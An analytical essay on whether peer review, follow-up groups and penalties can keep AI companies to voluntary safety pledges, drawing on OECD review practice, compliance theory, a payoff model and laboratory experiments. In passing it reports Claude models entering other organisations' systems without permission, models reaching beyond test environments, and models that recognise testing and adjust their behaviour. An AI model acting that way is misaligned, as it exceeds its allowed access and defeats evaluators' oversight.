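# Whether peer review and follow-up can sustain voluntary AI safety commitments

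## Voluntary commitments, peer review and follow-up: what the terms mean

A voluntary commitment, or pledge, is a public promise of future conduct that carries no legal penalty of its own if the signatory (the company or government that made it) breaks it. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have made their main safety promises in this form. They have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, to protect the files that hold a trained model from theft, and, in the extreme case, to hold back a model whose risks they cannot contain. Governments often hosted the signing but mostly did not set up a body to check whether the signatories kept their promises.

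Regular review might partly substitute for legal penalties. Governments have reviewed one another's policies for decades on this theory, most of all at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies. It is much less clear that the method would get a handful of competing companies to keep their promises about AI.

In August 2026 the large AI companies met US officials at the White House to end confusion over how frontier models are regulated. Nolan (2026) reported on smaller developers' complaints in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. On 29 September six companies signed a new voluntary accord with President Trump. Before the signing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations'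 systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed tests in which models reached beyond the test environment.

### One review cycle, step by step

*Peer Review* (Pagani, 2002) defines peer review as the systematic examination and assessment of one state's performance by other states, to help it make better policy, adopt best practices and comply with agreed standards. The OECD uses this definition. For AI pledges, "signatory" can replace "state". The OECD explains in a short public description that countries take turns reviewing and being reviewed, so none feels singled out.

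The OECD's *L'examen par les pairs* (2003), a chapter based on Pagani's study, distinguishes peer review from related procedures. Unlike a court, peer reviewers never issue a binding judgment. They establish what happened, as a fact-finding mission does, but they also judge performance. Under a reporting system, states send periodic reports to an independent body for analysis. Peer review adds a dialogue in which the reviewed state has to answer the reviewers' questions. This dialogue matters for AI, where review has tended to stop at the report.

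OECD committees differ in how they conduct reviews and how often. As of 2003, economic surveys took place every 12 to 18 months and environmental reviews every six or seven years. The Development Assistance Committee (DAC), whose members give foreign aid, has published an unusually full account of its review cycle. The steps below follow the OECD's *DAC Peer Review Methodology, Updated 2023* (2023), with some details from its earlier *Information Note on the DAC Peer Review Process* (2007).

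1. Self-report. At least eight weeks before the reviewers visit its headquarters, the member submits a self-assessment of its strengths, its difficulties and its progress on the last review's recommendations. The review team also asks the member's partners for their view, so it does not start from the member's account alone.
2. Questions from reviewers. Officials from two other member countries and staff of the OECD secretariat normally spend four or five days at the member's headquarters. They meet ministries, the national audit authority, members of parliament and civil society groups. They then visit a country that receives the member's aid. The member proposes at least three countries and the team chooses.
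3. Assessment. The team drafts a report, the member checks the facts, and the two sides discuss the findings before the team writes its recommendations. Under the 2007 procedure the member could check the analysis in advance but did not get an early look at the draft recommendations.
4. Discussion. The whole committee meets to debate the findings and question the member. In 2007 a member that disagreed had to object in this meeting, in front of its peers, so that only objections they found legitimate could change the text.
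5. Published recommendations. The committee approves the report in writing and the OECD puts it on its website.
6. Report on what was done. The member writes a response within six months, and the secretariat carries out a mid-term review within three years. The OECD strongly recommends this follow-up but stops short of requiring it. The next full review returns to the same recommendations.

This process is slow and fairly expensive. The secretariat agrees the timetable a year before a review begins, and in 2007 each member had a review every four to five years on average. Frontier developers can release several generations of models in that time.

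The cycle ends in advice, so any force it has must come from what the OECD calls peer pressure. This pressure can come through formal recommendations, private conversations, publicity, comparisons and sometimes rankings, all of which may influence public opinion and officials at home. Rankings help only if the participants have accepted clear rules beforehand. Otherwise, according to the 2003 chapter, the review can turn into a diplomatic quarrel over the rankings.

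The same chapter identifies undue influence by the reviewed country as the greatest threat to a review's credibility, and recommends that no country be able to block its own report. Yet in most OECD reviews, the final report is adopted by consensus, and the reviewed country takes part in the negotiation. The OECD's working group on bribery is an exception. Its reviews are compulsory for countries that joined the Anti-Bribery Convention, the reviewed country has no veto, and the OECD publishes every report. However, these reviews monitor compliance with a binding treaty, so they are an imperfect model for reviewing a voluntary pledge.

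Practitioners also disagree about what peer review is for. The OECD includes compliance among its purposes and calls it "soft enforcement". A UN brief, by contrast, says that peer review "is not a compliance mechanism" and is no substitute for courts or formal monitoring. Comley (2007), in *Peer review in the context of regional integration*, a speech by a former vice-chair of the OECD's economic review committee, distinguished learning from peers, support for reforms a government already wants, and pressure to do what it does not want. Comley thought that pressure rarely if ever works unless the government comes to see the policy as in its own interest, and that adding sanctions takes the exercise outside "pure peer review". Using peer review to keep AI companies to their promises would rely mainly on pressure, the element in which Comley had least confidence.

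### Who judges, what they see and who publishes

Peer review is one of several ways to check a pledge. A follow-up group is a standing body that works between the meetings where signatories make pledges, collecting reports, tracking progress and preparing the next round. An external audit is an assessment by an independent organisation with access to non-public information. An outside scorecard is a rating by researchers or campaigners who are not controlled by the signatories and work mainly from public information.

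| Form of check | Who judges | What they can see | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | Other signatories, often with a secretariat's help | What the reviewed signatory supplies, its answers to questions, and what visits turn up | Usually the organisation that hosts the review |
| Follow-up group | The group's members or staff, who mostly track progress | The reports that signatories send in | The group, or the meeting it serves |
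| External audit | An independent organisation | Internal records, systems and staff, as far as the contract or the law allows | Often the audited company, if anyone |
| Outside scorecard | Researchers or campaigners | Mainly public documents and behaviour | The raters |

Real arrangements mix these forms. In the DAC's reviews, other governments make the judgments, but the OECD secretariat drafts the report and carries out the mid-term check, which is follow-up work. An auditor described as "independent" may see far more than a campaigner can, but may still depend on the audited company for fees, access and permission to publish. A campaigner needs no permission, but may be unable to tell whether a company ran a test properly, or ran it at all.

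### Three ways a pledge fails

Suppose a developer promises to publish safety test results for every new model within 30 days of release and to send the other signatories a progress report each January.

A lapse occurs when a signatory stops reporting, misses a deadline or drops out of the review. In the example, January passes and the developer sends no progress report. It may have published all its test results on time, but the other signatories have no report to judge it by.

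A target is unmet when a signatory still takes part in the review but hasn't done what it committed to do. In this case, the developer sends its January report and answers every question, but the report shows that it released two models without publishing any results.

Weakening a pledge means rewriting it so that conduct that would have broken it no longer does. In March the developer changes "every new model" to "every model that we consider a major advance". In April it releases a model that it does not consider a major advance and publishes no results, which the revised pledge allows. Tightening a pledge or replacing a test that has stopped being informative does not count as weakening.

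Each failure requires different evidence. Anyone with the list of deadlines can spot a lapse. An unmet target may stay hidden unless the company admits it or somebody inspects its records. A reviewer can catch a weakening only with the old text and a reason to compare it with the new one. Participation figures therefore reveal little about performance, because every signatory can file on time every year even if none of them does what it promised.

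### The AI pledges

Four pledges come up repeatedly in the debate over AI companies' promises.

- White House commitments, July 2023. Seven companies, among them OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, promised the Biden administration that they would test models inside and outside the company before release, protect unreleased models from theft and report publicly on what their models can and cannot do. The text provided for no reviewer and no reporting cycle.
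- G7 Hiroshima code of conduct, October 2023. The G7 governments drew up 11 voluntary actions for organisations that develop advanced AI, and in 2024 asked the OECD to find ways of monitoring adoption. The result, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, opened in February 2025 and drew 25 reports in its first round. Organisations answer standard questions about their own practices. By the OECD's own distinction that is a reporting system, without the mutual questioning that makes a peer review.
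- Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024. Sixteen companies from several regions promised to publish a safety framework, a policy on which AI capabilities they treat as dangerous and what they will do when a model reaches them. They set themselves a deadline, the AI summit in France in February 2025, but the text created no review body. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that further organisations had joined by 7 February 2025.
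- White House accord, September 2026. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor and a board committee to receive the auditor's reports. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord sets no penalties and leaves open who picks the auditors and what standards they apply.

Before the text of the accord came out, Trump described it in terms that suggest peer review, telling reporters, "They're really going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). In the text, the companies agree to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and each is to work with its own auditor, but they do not agree to examine one another's performance. Trump also suggested a committee of about ten people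 to "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Depending on its powers, this committee could serve as a follow-up group.

The Seoul text gives a reviewer more to work with. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an online archive of AI policy documents, has eight numbered paragraphs. The first six cover how companies assess risk, where they set the thresholds beyond which a risk is intolerable, how they will stay below them, and who inside the company is responsible. A note adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. In paragraph VII the companies promise to:

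> "Provide public transparency on the implementation of the above (I-VI)"

As an exception, companies may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The text doesn't assign anyone else to weigh that balance, so in practice each company does it for itself. Companies should still share the withheld detail with "trusted actors" such as their home governments, "as appropriate".

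Paragraph VIII comes closest to outside review. It commits companies to explain "how, if at all," governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing the companies' risks, their frameworks and their adherence to them. On a literal reading, a company could comply by explaining that no outsider takes part. The Seoul commitments therefore include only the self-report from the OECD cycle and leave the other steps optional.

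The commitments also allow for revision. The companies' approaches to all eight paragraphs "may evolve in the future", provided that the companies publish the changes and their reasons. The drafters cited the changing state of the science, which is a fair reason not to fix a safety policy permanently in 2024. But the clause does not distinguish between revisions that improve a framework and revisions that weaken it. A company that loosens its thresholds and publishes the change with its reasons has followed the procedure. A reviewer who objects would have to argue from the text's broad outcomes, such as that companies "effectively identify, assess and manage risks".

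## Three views on whether review can keep promises

A reviewer who can argue only from the text of a pledge may still have some influence over the company that made it. Lawyers and political scientists have argued since the early 1990s about how much influence this kind of review has, at first over treaties between states. People who study industry codes and AI policy have since taken sides in much the same dispute.

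On the managerial view, signatories mostly intend to keep their promises and review helps them do so. On the enforcement view, review without penalties fails wherever a signatory gains by breaking its promise. On the backing view, companies can police themselves if their reviews have backing, meaning that something outside the review, such as a law, a regulator, an insurer or a buyer, imposes consequences for a bad one. These labels simplify, since several writers who hold one view accept a good deal of another.

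### The managerial view: most failures are not cheating

In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that states tend to keep their international agreements. They admit that nobody can prove this, since there is no sensible way to weigh Iraq's respect for Turkey's border against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. But they find it more useful than assuming that states break agreements whenever it suits them, which leads to a reliance on sanctions that are costly, hard to organise and rarely used.

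They give several reasons to expect compliance. Governments lack the resources to reweigh the pros and cons of every rule, so officials follow the rule unless somebody makes a strong case for breaking it. States also negotiate what they sign, often for years, so a treaty reflects their interests to some degree. And officials feel obliged to obey what their country has ratified.

When signatories do fall short, Chayes and Chayes think the usual causes involve no bad faith.

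- Vague terms. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences required early-warning radars to stand on the "periphery" of a country's territory. The Soviet Union built some of them as far as 400 kilometres from the border, which arguably complied and arguably did not.
- Lack of capacity. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals, only about half of its members had fully met their duty to report their annual consumption. A group of experts found that most of the others were developing countries that could not produce the figures without technical help.
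- Time. A treaty may require changes to a whole economy, so a snapshot taken in the early years can make a willing state look like a cheat.

AI pledges plausibly have the same problems. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments agreed to manage risks "effectively", a word that two honest engineers could interpret differently. A small developer may lack the specialists to test whether its model would help someone build a biological weapon. Securing a model's files against a foreign intelligence service could take years. A fine would not supply the missing specialists, but a reviewer who noticed they were missing might be able to refer the company to someone who could help.

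Chayes and Chayes call their preferred remedy "jawboning". The other signatories ask an apparent offender to explain itself, then examine its reasons in public and private meetings. When a reason turns out to be fair, the parties clarify the rule or send assistance. Once the offender runs out of excuses, it has to choose between conforming and openly defying a rule it agreed to. Chayes and Chayes think this choice is very uncomfortable even for a powerful state.

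Their main example is a large Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Moscow claimed for years that the radar tracked objects in space and so fell outside the missile defence treaty, but it eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. The United States had linked progress on future arms agreements to the outcome, so Moscow was not responding to persuasion alone.

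Chayes and Chayes also don't expect perfect compliance. American police mostly ignore drivers who exceed the highway limit by ten miles an hour, and treaty members put up with late reports when little depends on them. Members respond more strongly when a breach could bring down the whole agreement, so the managerial view allows coercion, as long as it is rare. In 1989, after a steep fall in East African elephant numbers, the United States and several European governments pressed Japan to accept a ban on the ivory trade, although the treaty allowed it to opt out. The United States hinted at trade sanctions, and Japan risked losing its chance to host the next meeting.

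Review can also work through learning and professional reputation. Chayes and Chayes describe treaty-making at its best as a way for governments to learn what their interests are, and regular review could continue that process. They also cite the early years of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the postwar treaty on trade barriers, when many of the officials at its meetings had helped draft it and would have been personally embarrassed to break its rules. An AI company's safety staff might feel something similar if they had to defend their framework every year to counterparts at rival companies, who may be former colleagues or future employers.

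Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) make a related case for AI in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, drawing eight lessons from aviation and nuclear power, where they found that industry consortia had been key to improving safety. They argue that voluntary initiatives can apply AI companies' expertise and resources to emerging risks without overburdening the companies. They direct five recommendations to consortia such as the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, and two to national regulators.

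The argument is somewhat weaker for pledges than for treaties. It relies partly on treaties being legally binding and on officials taking the law seriously, but a company's promise to a government is not legally binding. Chayes and Chayes offer one encouraging precedent, the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, whose human rights provisions were not legally binding either. They count human rights agreements of this kind among the catalysts of the revolutions in Eastern Europe at the end of the 1980s. But those revolutions came well over a decade later, and most of the pressure came from the signatories' own citizens.

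### The enforcement view: signatories keep easy promises

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accept that states usually comply with treaties and rarely punish breaches, but they dispute the conclusion that punishment is therefore unimportant.

They illustrate the mistake with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cuts to rehearsal time have done any harm. She attends 15 concerts in her own district and 15 in a district that made no cuts, counts the mistakes, and finds few in either. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

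States tend to choose treaties they can comply with. Downs and colleagues therefore consider a treaty's "depth", meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. If most treaties are shallow, compliance will be high whether or not anyone enforces them, and we can't infer from the compliance rate how a deeper treaty would fare.

The same caution applies to AI pledges. A company that already tested its models gave up little by promising the White House in 2023 that it would test them. Promising to hold back a finished model while competitors release theirs would be a much deeper commitment. Even if companies kept nine promises out of ten, the value of that record would depend greatly on which one they broke.

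To show why deeper agreements need enforcement, Downs and colleagues model two countries that start with tariffs of 100 percent and can agree to lower them. Each country values the next period at 95 percent of the present one. If one cheats, the other returns to high tariffs for a set number of periods. To sustain a 5 percent tariff cut, the punishment needs to last only two periods. Deeper cuts need longer punishments because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty. Even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

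Their historical evidence fits this pattern but is not conclusive. They cite research suggesting that the Montreal Protocol mostly formalised reductions that polluters were already prepared to make. By contrast, the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was ambitious, and the United States, Japan and Italy all built warships over the agreed limits. One Japanese cruiser was 20 percent larger than announced, which is hard to explain by vague wording or lack of capacity. In trade, governments that wanted deeper rules also created stronger penalties. Under GATT, a country could veto a ruling against itself. GATT's successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO), automatically authorises retaliation unless the offender withdraws the practice or pays compensation, or the members unanimously object.

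They admit that some cases fit their argument poorly. For example, the arms agreements at the end of the Cold War made deep cuts with little provision for enforcement, although the Soviet system was collapsing at the time. They also concede that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for international cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution combined. But they argue that policymakers know little about how to produce such changes deliberately, and rather more about penalties.

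The two camps explain the same case differently. From 1954 an international treaty limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but captains widely ignored it because nobody could see what they were doing. In 1978 governments instead required new tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water, and compliance came close to 100 percent. Chayes and Chayes argue that this shows the value of a rule that inspectors can easily check. Downs and colleagues point out that port authorities could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Since the easy check and the heavy penalty were introduced together, we can't tell from this case which of them raised compliance. The case still suggests that AI pledges should avoid promises that only the company can check.

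*The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox 2003) applies similar reasoning to companies, drawing on Lenox's earlier studies with Andrew King and Jennifer Nash. When outsiders cannot tell careful companies from careless ones, an accident at any of them damages the whole industry. A better shared reputation likewise benefits every company, including those that contribute nothing to it.

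A voluntary scheme can make this worse. If membership makes a company look responsible and nobody checks its conduct, poor performers have the most to gain from joining. Economists call this adverse selection, and Lenox reports signs of it in the American chemical industry, where dirtier companies were generally more likely to join. Members may also make less effort after joining because membership already protects them from criticism, a problem known as moral hazard. The scheme's organisers can do little about either problem, because fines and boycotts may break competition law and a company that expects punishment can leave.

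For frontier AI, moral hazard is probably the bigger concern. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and the same companies have signed most of the pledges, so signing does not distinguish good companies from bad ones. But if a signature reassures governments, each company has less reason to spend money on keeping its commitments.

### The backing view: self-regulation with something behind it

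Gunningham and Rees (1997), in *Industry Self-Regulation*, argue that economists largely ignored self-regulation and that regulatory scholars dismissed it too soon. They think it can be effective and efficient, at least in some settings. They attribute this partly to what they call "industrial morality", an industry's shared norms about how a responsible company behaves, but they also give weight to outside pressure and the role of governments and third parties.

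Political scientists call the possibility of government intervention the "shadow of hierarchy". Héritier and Lehmkuhl (2008), in *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance*, use the phrase for legislative and executive decisions and ask whether newer forms of governance can deal with problems effectively without that shadow. Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, studied voluntary environmental agreements at the European level and found that the threat of legislation made industries willing to regulate themselves.

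Jennifer Nash similarly found that American trade associations policed their members only in industries that the public and government considered unsafe or untrustworthy. Policing members risks driving them away, since they can get much of the benefit of an association's lobbying without belonging.

These findings mainly explain why industries make promises. It is less clear whether the threat of a law also makes them keep those promises. If a company signs to prevent legislation and legislators then lose interest, it has achieved its aim and may do less, so the threat has to last as long as the pledge.

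In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King is more specific about what keeps a scheme going. His first requirement is a direct penalty for companies that break the rules, followed by clear and impartial checks, often by a third party. Members also need a forum where they can change the rules as circumstances change. Competition law limits what an association may do to its members, so effective schemes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation. King cites the chemical industry's programme, whose record appeared to improve after it added outside verification and a disciplinary system.

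Writers on AI often present pledges as a step towards law. The White House commitments of 2023 were meant to last until regulations on largely the same issues came into force. Morar and Trivedi (2023), in *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count*, welcomed the commitments as a first step but wanted deadlines, interim reports, independent audits and a role for civil society in setting standards. They also wanted companies and civil society to agree on consequences for companies that did not keep their commitments. They thought even a pledge with all these features would not be a substitute for legislation.

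*The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, which Wildeford wrote from the Paris AI summit in February 2025, describes how voluntary practices might become law. Individual companies try out a safety practice, governments and industry turn it into a shared commitment, and the practices that prove workable become the industry norm. Legislators can then make the norm compulsory if too few companies follow it. Airlines and regulators went through a similar sequence. Even before a new law exists, a widely adopted pledge could make careless conduct more expensive, because judges deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what comparable companies do.

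Wildeford was not confident that there would be enough time for this with AI. Aviation had decades to develop its safety rules, and AI capabilities were advancing much faster. Regulation also usually improves after failures, which requires people to survive them. The collapse of the Austin Dam in 1911 killed 78 people and led to Pennsylvania's first dam safety law, but a sufficiently bad AI accident might leave nobody able to legislate. And a company can drop its pledge with little consequence unless governments and the public are watching.

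Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses a definition of accountability under which outsiders must be able to see what an organisation does, require it to justify itself before a competent body, and impose consequences if its performance is unsatisfactory. A good peer review can provide the first two. The managerial camp thinks these are usually enough without consequences, and the other two camps do not.

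### An illustration: when keeping a pledge pays

A simple version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how review and penalties interact. Each party would rather break a shared rule today, but all of them do better over time if everyone keeps it. Xinyuan Dai notes that this model has dominated research on international institutions since the mid-1980s, with institutions supplying the information about who has complied. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

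Suppose that several AI companies have made the same pledge.

- g is what a company gains, once, by breaking it.
- b is what the company gains in each period in which everyone complies.
- d, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor, or how much a benefit in the next period is worth to the company compared with the same benefit now.
- p is the probability that the review detects a breach.
- L is any further loss that follows detection, such as a fine or a cancelled contract.

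A company that breaks the pledge gains g straight away. If the review misses the breach, nothing else changes. If the review detects it, the company loses L and cooperation ends for good, so the company also loses b in every later period. Those lost benefits are worth db + d²b + d³b and so on, which adds up to db/(1 − d). Keeping the pledge pays if the gain from a breach is no larger than the expected loss:

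g ≤ p × (L + db/(1 − d))

In the cases below, b is always 2.

| Case | g | d | p | L | Expected loss | Does keeping the pledge pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak review | 10 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 2.4 | No |
| Strong review | 10 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 7.2 | No |
| Weak review with a penalty | 10 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 4 | 3.6 | No |
| Strong review with a penalty | 10 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 4 | 10.8 | Yes |
| Strong review, more patient company | 10 | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0 | 10.2 | Yes |
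| Strong review with a penalty, less patient company | 10 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 4 | 5.4 | No |
| Weak review of an easy promise | 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 2.4 | Yes |

In this example, better review raises the chance of detection from 0.3 to 0.9, which triples the expected loss from a breach, from 2.4 to 7.2. That is still less than the gain of 10, and even certain detection would raise the expected loss only to 8. With a 0.9 chance of detection, adding a penalty of 4 raises the expected loss to 10.8, so the pledge holds. With a 0.3 chance, the penalty would have to exceed 25 to have the same effect. Review and penalties therefore make each other more useful, which is the main idea behind the backing view.

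The easy promise holds under weak review, even with no penalty. Downs and colleagues made this point with their orchestra example. An observer who saw only the easy promise might conclude that weak review works, and then be surprised when it failed on a harder one.

The managerial view also has some support. If the companies learned enough from the reviews to raise the value of cooperation from 2 to 2.8 per period, strong review would be enough without a penalty. The same would be true if patience rose slightly, from 0.8 to 0.85. If exposure embarrasses a company's staff or makes it harder to recruit, that loss belongs in L even though no authority imposed it.

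In AI, patience could easily fall instead. A company may expect its next model to give it a decisive lead, meaning an advantage so large that its rivals can no longer catch up. It would then care little about their future cooperation, and d would fall. When d is 0.8, all future cooperation is worth four periods of benefits to the company. At 0.5 it is worth only one. Strong review and a penalty of 4 would then no longer sustain the pledge, and the penalty would have to rise to about 9. A decisive lead would probably also increase g. A pledge among AI companies could therefore work well for years and break down just when the most powerful systems were about to arrive. At that stage, only a penalty that takes effect immediately, and that the leading company cannot escape, would still matter much.

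The model assumes that every breach is a choice, so it leaves out breaches by companies that misread a vague clause or lacked the staff to comply, which Chayes and Chayes regard as the usual case. It also assumes that reviewers never accuse an innocent company. If they sometimes did, ending all cooperation after a single finding would destroy a pledge that everyone was trying to keep.

The other companies may also prefer to overlook a breach, because they lose their own benefits if they punish it by ending cooperation. If there are more than two companies, the others may also continue cooperating without the offender. Chayes and Chayes expect most members of an agreement to tolerate some defection, up to a tipping point.

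Detection may be harder than a single probability suggests. Rost notes that recent AI models can recognise when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour, a problem that full access to a model's internal files and training records does not solve. Even a candid company might not know that its model had crossed a threshold in its safety framework.

Finally, g and b measure only what the company gains. They leave out the harm a breach could do to everyone else, which the pledge is meant to prevent. A company may benefit from keeping its pledge in 99 cases out of 100, but the pledge may still be inadequate if a breach in the remaining case causes a disaster.

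### Five points of disagreement

1. Does review change conduct? The managerial camp expects companies to behave differently when they have to explain themselves to informed critics. The enforcement camp replies that good results may only show that the companies promised what they already planned to do. A high compliance rate fits both accounts. To tell them apart, one would have to compare signatories under review with similar signatories who made the same promise without it, or find out what the companies would otherwise have done.

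2. Do repeated rounds correct failures? If most failures come from unclear terms and lack of capacity, they should become rarer as reviewers clarify the terms and companies gain experience. If they come from incentives, the cheap problems should disappear and the expensive ones should return in every report. Timing matters here as well. A method that needs several rounds to work is of limited use against a failure that nobody can afford even once.

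3. Can rivals be candid with one another? Jawboning depends on frank questions and honest answers, but AI companies have trade secrets to protect and may want to damage a competitor. They may also go easy on one another. Downs and colleagues suggest that political leaders keep trade penalties low because they expect to break the rules themselves one day. A company that foresees missing its own targets has the same reason to write a gentle review.

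4. Is backing necessary, and if so, what kind? For the managerial camp, sanctions are a last resort for the rare wilful offender. The enforcement camp thinks that any demanding promise needs them, though it does not insist that a government impose them. Those who favour backing disagree among themselves about whether the threat of a law is enough or whether the law has to exist.

5. Does the promise itself stay fixed? Chayes and Chayes see change as a strength, because it lets governments start with modest duties and add to them. The ozone agreement of 1985 required little more than cooperation on research. Two years later the Montreal Protocol required members to halve their consumption of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by 2000, and in 1990 they agreed to phase them out completely. But promises can also get weaker. In the model, a company that rewrites its pledge before acting commits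 no breach, so there is nothing for the review to detect and no penalty applies. Governments had to agree on each change to the ozone rules together, whereas each AI company can revise its own safety framework.

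## Does review change conduct or only promises? The experiments

A company has no need to rewrite an undemanding pledge, so a fair test of review has to measure both how much signatories promise and what they then do. Researchers can measure both in a laboratory, and can compare groups that play a game with review to groups that play it without. Most of these experiments imitate the 2015 Paris Agreement, under which each country sets its own climate target and then submits to review.

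### Grades from fellow players

In *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) put 195 students in Magdeburg, Germany, into groups of five. Each student could keep or contribute five black chips worth 10 cents each and 15 red chips worth €1 each. Every contributed chip, of either colour, paid five cents to each member of the group. The group also faced a catastrophe that would cost every member €20. It was certain to happen if the group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, and each chip beyond 50 cut the chance by two percentage points. A group had only 25 black chips, so it could not reduce the chance of catastrophe without contributing red ones.

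Past the threshold, one more red chip cost its owner €1 and was worth about 45 cents to each member, mostly because it lowered the risk. It was worth €2.25 to the group, but its owner lost 55 cents. An expensive AI safety measure is similar if one developer pays for it and everyone shares the benefit.

The students first proposed targets for the group, and the median became the target. They then pledged individual amounts and contributed in two stages. Targets and pledges were not binding, and everyone saw all the numbers. In three of the four versions, the students also graded one another on the German school scale, from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient). Depending on the version, they did this after the pledges, between the two contribution stages, or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's payment.

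Average targets and pledges were higher in all three versions with grading, although some of the differences were only weakly significant. Contributions barely changed when the grading came early or midway. When it came last, they were 19 percent higher than without review, and the average chance of catastrophe was 62 percent instead of 84 percent. That improvement would be valuable if real, but the p-value was 0.112, so a difference at least this large would appear about one time in nine even if review had no effect. With only nine or ten groups in each version, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect.

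The students knew about the grading in advance, so even grading at the end could influence the targets set at the beginning. Barrett and Dannenberg's regressions suggest that grading affected contributions indirectly, through these targets. Students who expected grading right after the pledges or at the end proposed targets about 13 chips higher. Higher targets went with higher pledges, and students who saw high pledges expected the others to contribute more. Those who pledged more and expected more also contributed more. Grading had no detectable direct effect on contributions.

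Only the first step in this chain was randomized, however. Students who already meant to be generous may have pledged a lot and assumed others would too. If so, persuading a less generous student to pledge more would achieve little. Students who pledged little almost always gave little, but some who pledged a lot gave hardly anything.

The timing of the review also changed what the graders rewarded. Right after the pledges, a larger pledge earned a better grade, since the graders had nothing else to judge. Midway, only the first contribution affected the grade. At the end, larger contributions improved a student's grade, but for any given contribution, a larger pledge lowered it. A late review therefore discourages empty promises, but it also gives a cautious player a reason to promise less next time. The students also graded themselves far more kindly than their peers did. In the final review,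 they gave themselves an average of 2.4, where lower is better, while their peers gave them 3.6. This is a reason not to rely on companies' self-assessments.

### Fines and reputation over repeated rounds

Barrett and Dannenberg's students played for real only once. In *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* (Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim, 2025), players renewed their pledges repeatedly. The 371 participants, recruited at the National University of Singapore, played online in groups of three for 18 rounds. In each round, a player chose how many units to produce, from 0 to 40. Each unit earned 12 points, but a disaster could wipe out a player's earnings for the round. The probability of disaster was the group's total output divided by 100, then squared, so 60 units meant a 36 percent chance and 80 meant 64 percent. The group did best if everyone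 produced 19.2 units, but purely selfish players would each produce 25.8.

The first three rounds had no agreements and showed what each player normally produced. In most versions, players then pledged a maximum output for the next three rounds, voted on the whole set of pledges, and decided individually whether to join. They repeated this five times. Some versions automatically fined members 8 points for each unit they produced above their pledge. Some added peer evaluation, in which each player could give reputation points to one member of the group at the other's expense. The player with the most points at the end had a tree planted in their name.

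| Version | Average output | Players who joined | Pledges below the player's earlier output | Output choices that kept the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 23.5 | – | – | – |
| Peer evaluation only | 23.2 | – | – | – |
| Pledges | 23.6 | 85% | 33% | 90% |
| Pledges and peer evaluation | 23.5 | 89% | 16% | 94% |
| Pledges and fines | 24.0 | 80% | 19% | 98% |
| Pledges, fines and peer evaluation | 23.6 | 67% | 13% | 96% |

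None of the differences in output was statistically significant. Nearly all players kept their pledges because the pledges were easy to keep. The average pledge allowed between 25 and 27 units, more than the average player produced anyway. This is the school orchestra problem that Downs and colleagues described, in which high compliance does not show that behavior has improved.

Fines raised compliance from 90 to 98 percent, a difference that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They did not make pledges more ambitious, because a player could avoid the fine by pledging loosely or staying out.

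Peer evaluation may even have rewarded modest pledges. In the version without fines, 16 percent of pledges were below a player's earlier output with peer evaluation, compared with 33 percent without it. This could easily be chance, since the p-value of 0.049 rises to 0.196 after correction, although a regression found an effect in the same direction. Players gave fewer reputation points to those who produced more. But ambitious pledges earned no extra points, and in the version without fines unambitious ones earned more. A poor score also did not lead players to cut their output, once Del Ponte and colleagues allowed for the tendency of unusually high output to fall by itself.

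Review seems to have raised pledges in Magdeburg and perhaps lowered their ambition in Singapore, possibly because the Magdeburg students first agreed on a group target, which gave them something to measure a pledge against. The players in Singapore had no such target and had several chances to learn that a loose pledge was safe. Neither experiment varied these features separately, so this explanation is tentative.

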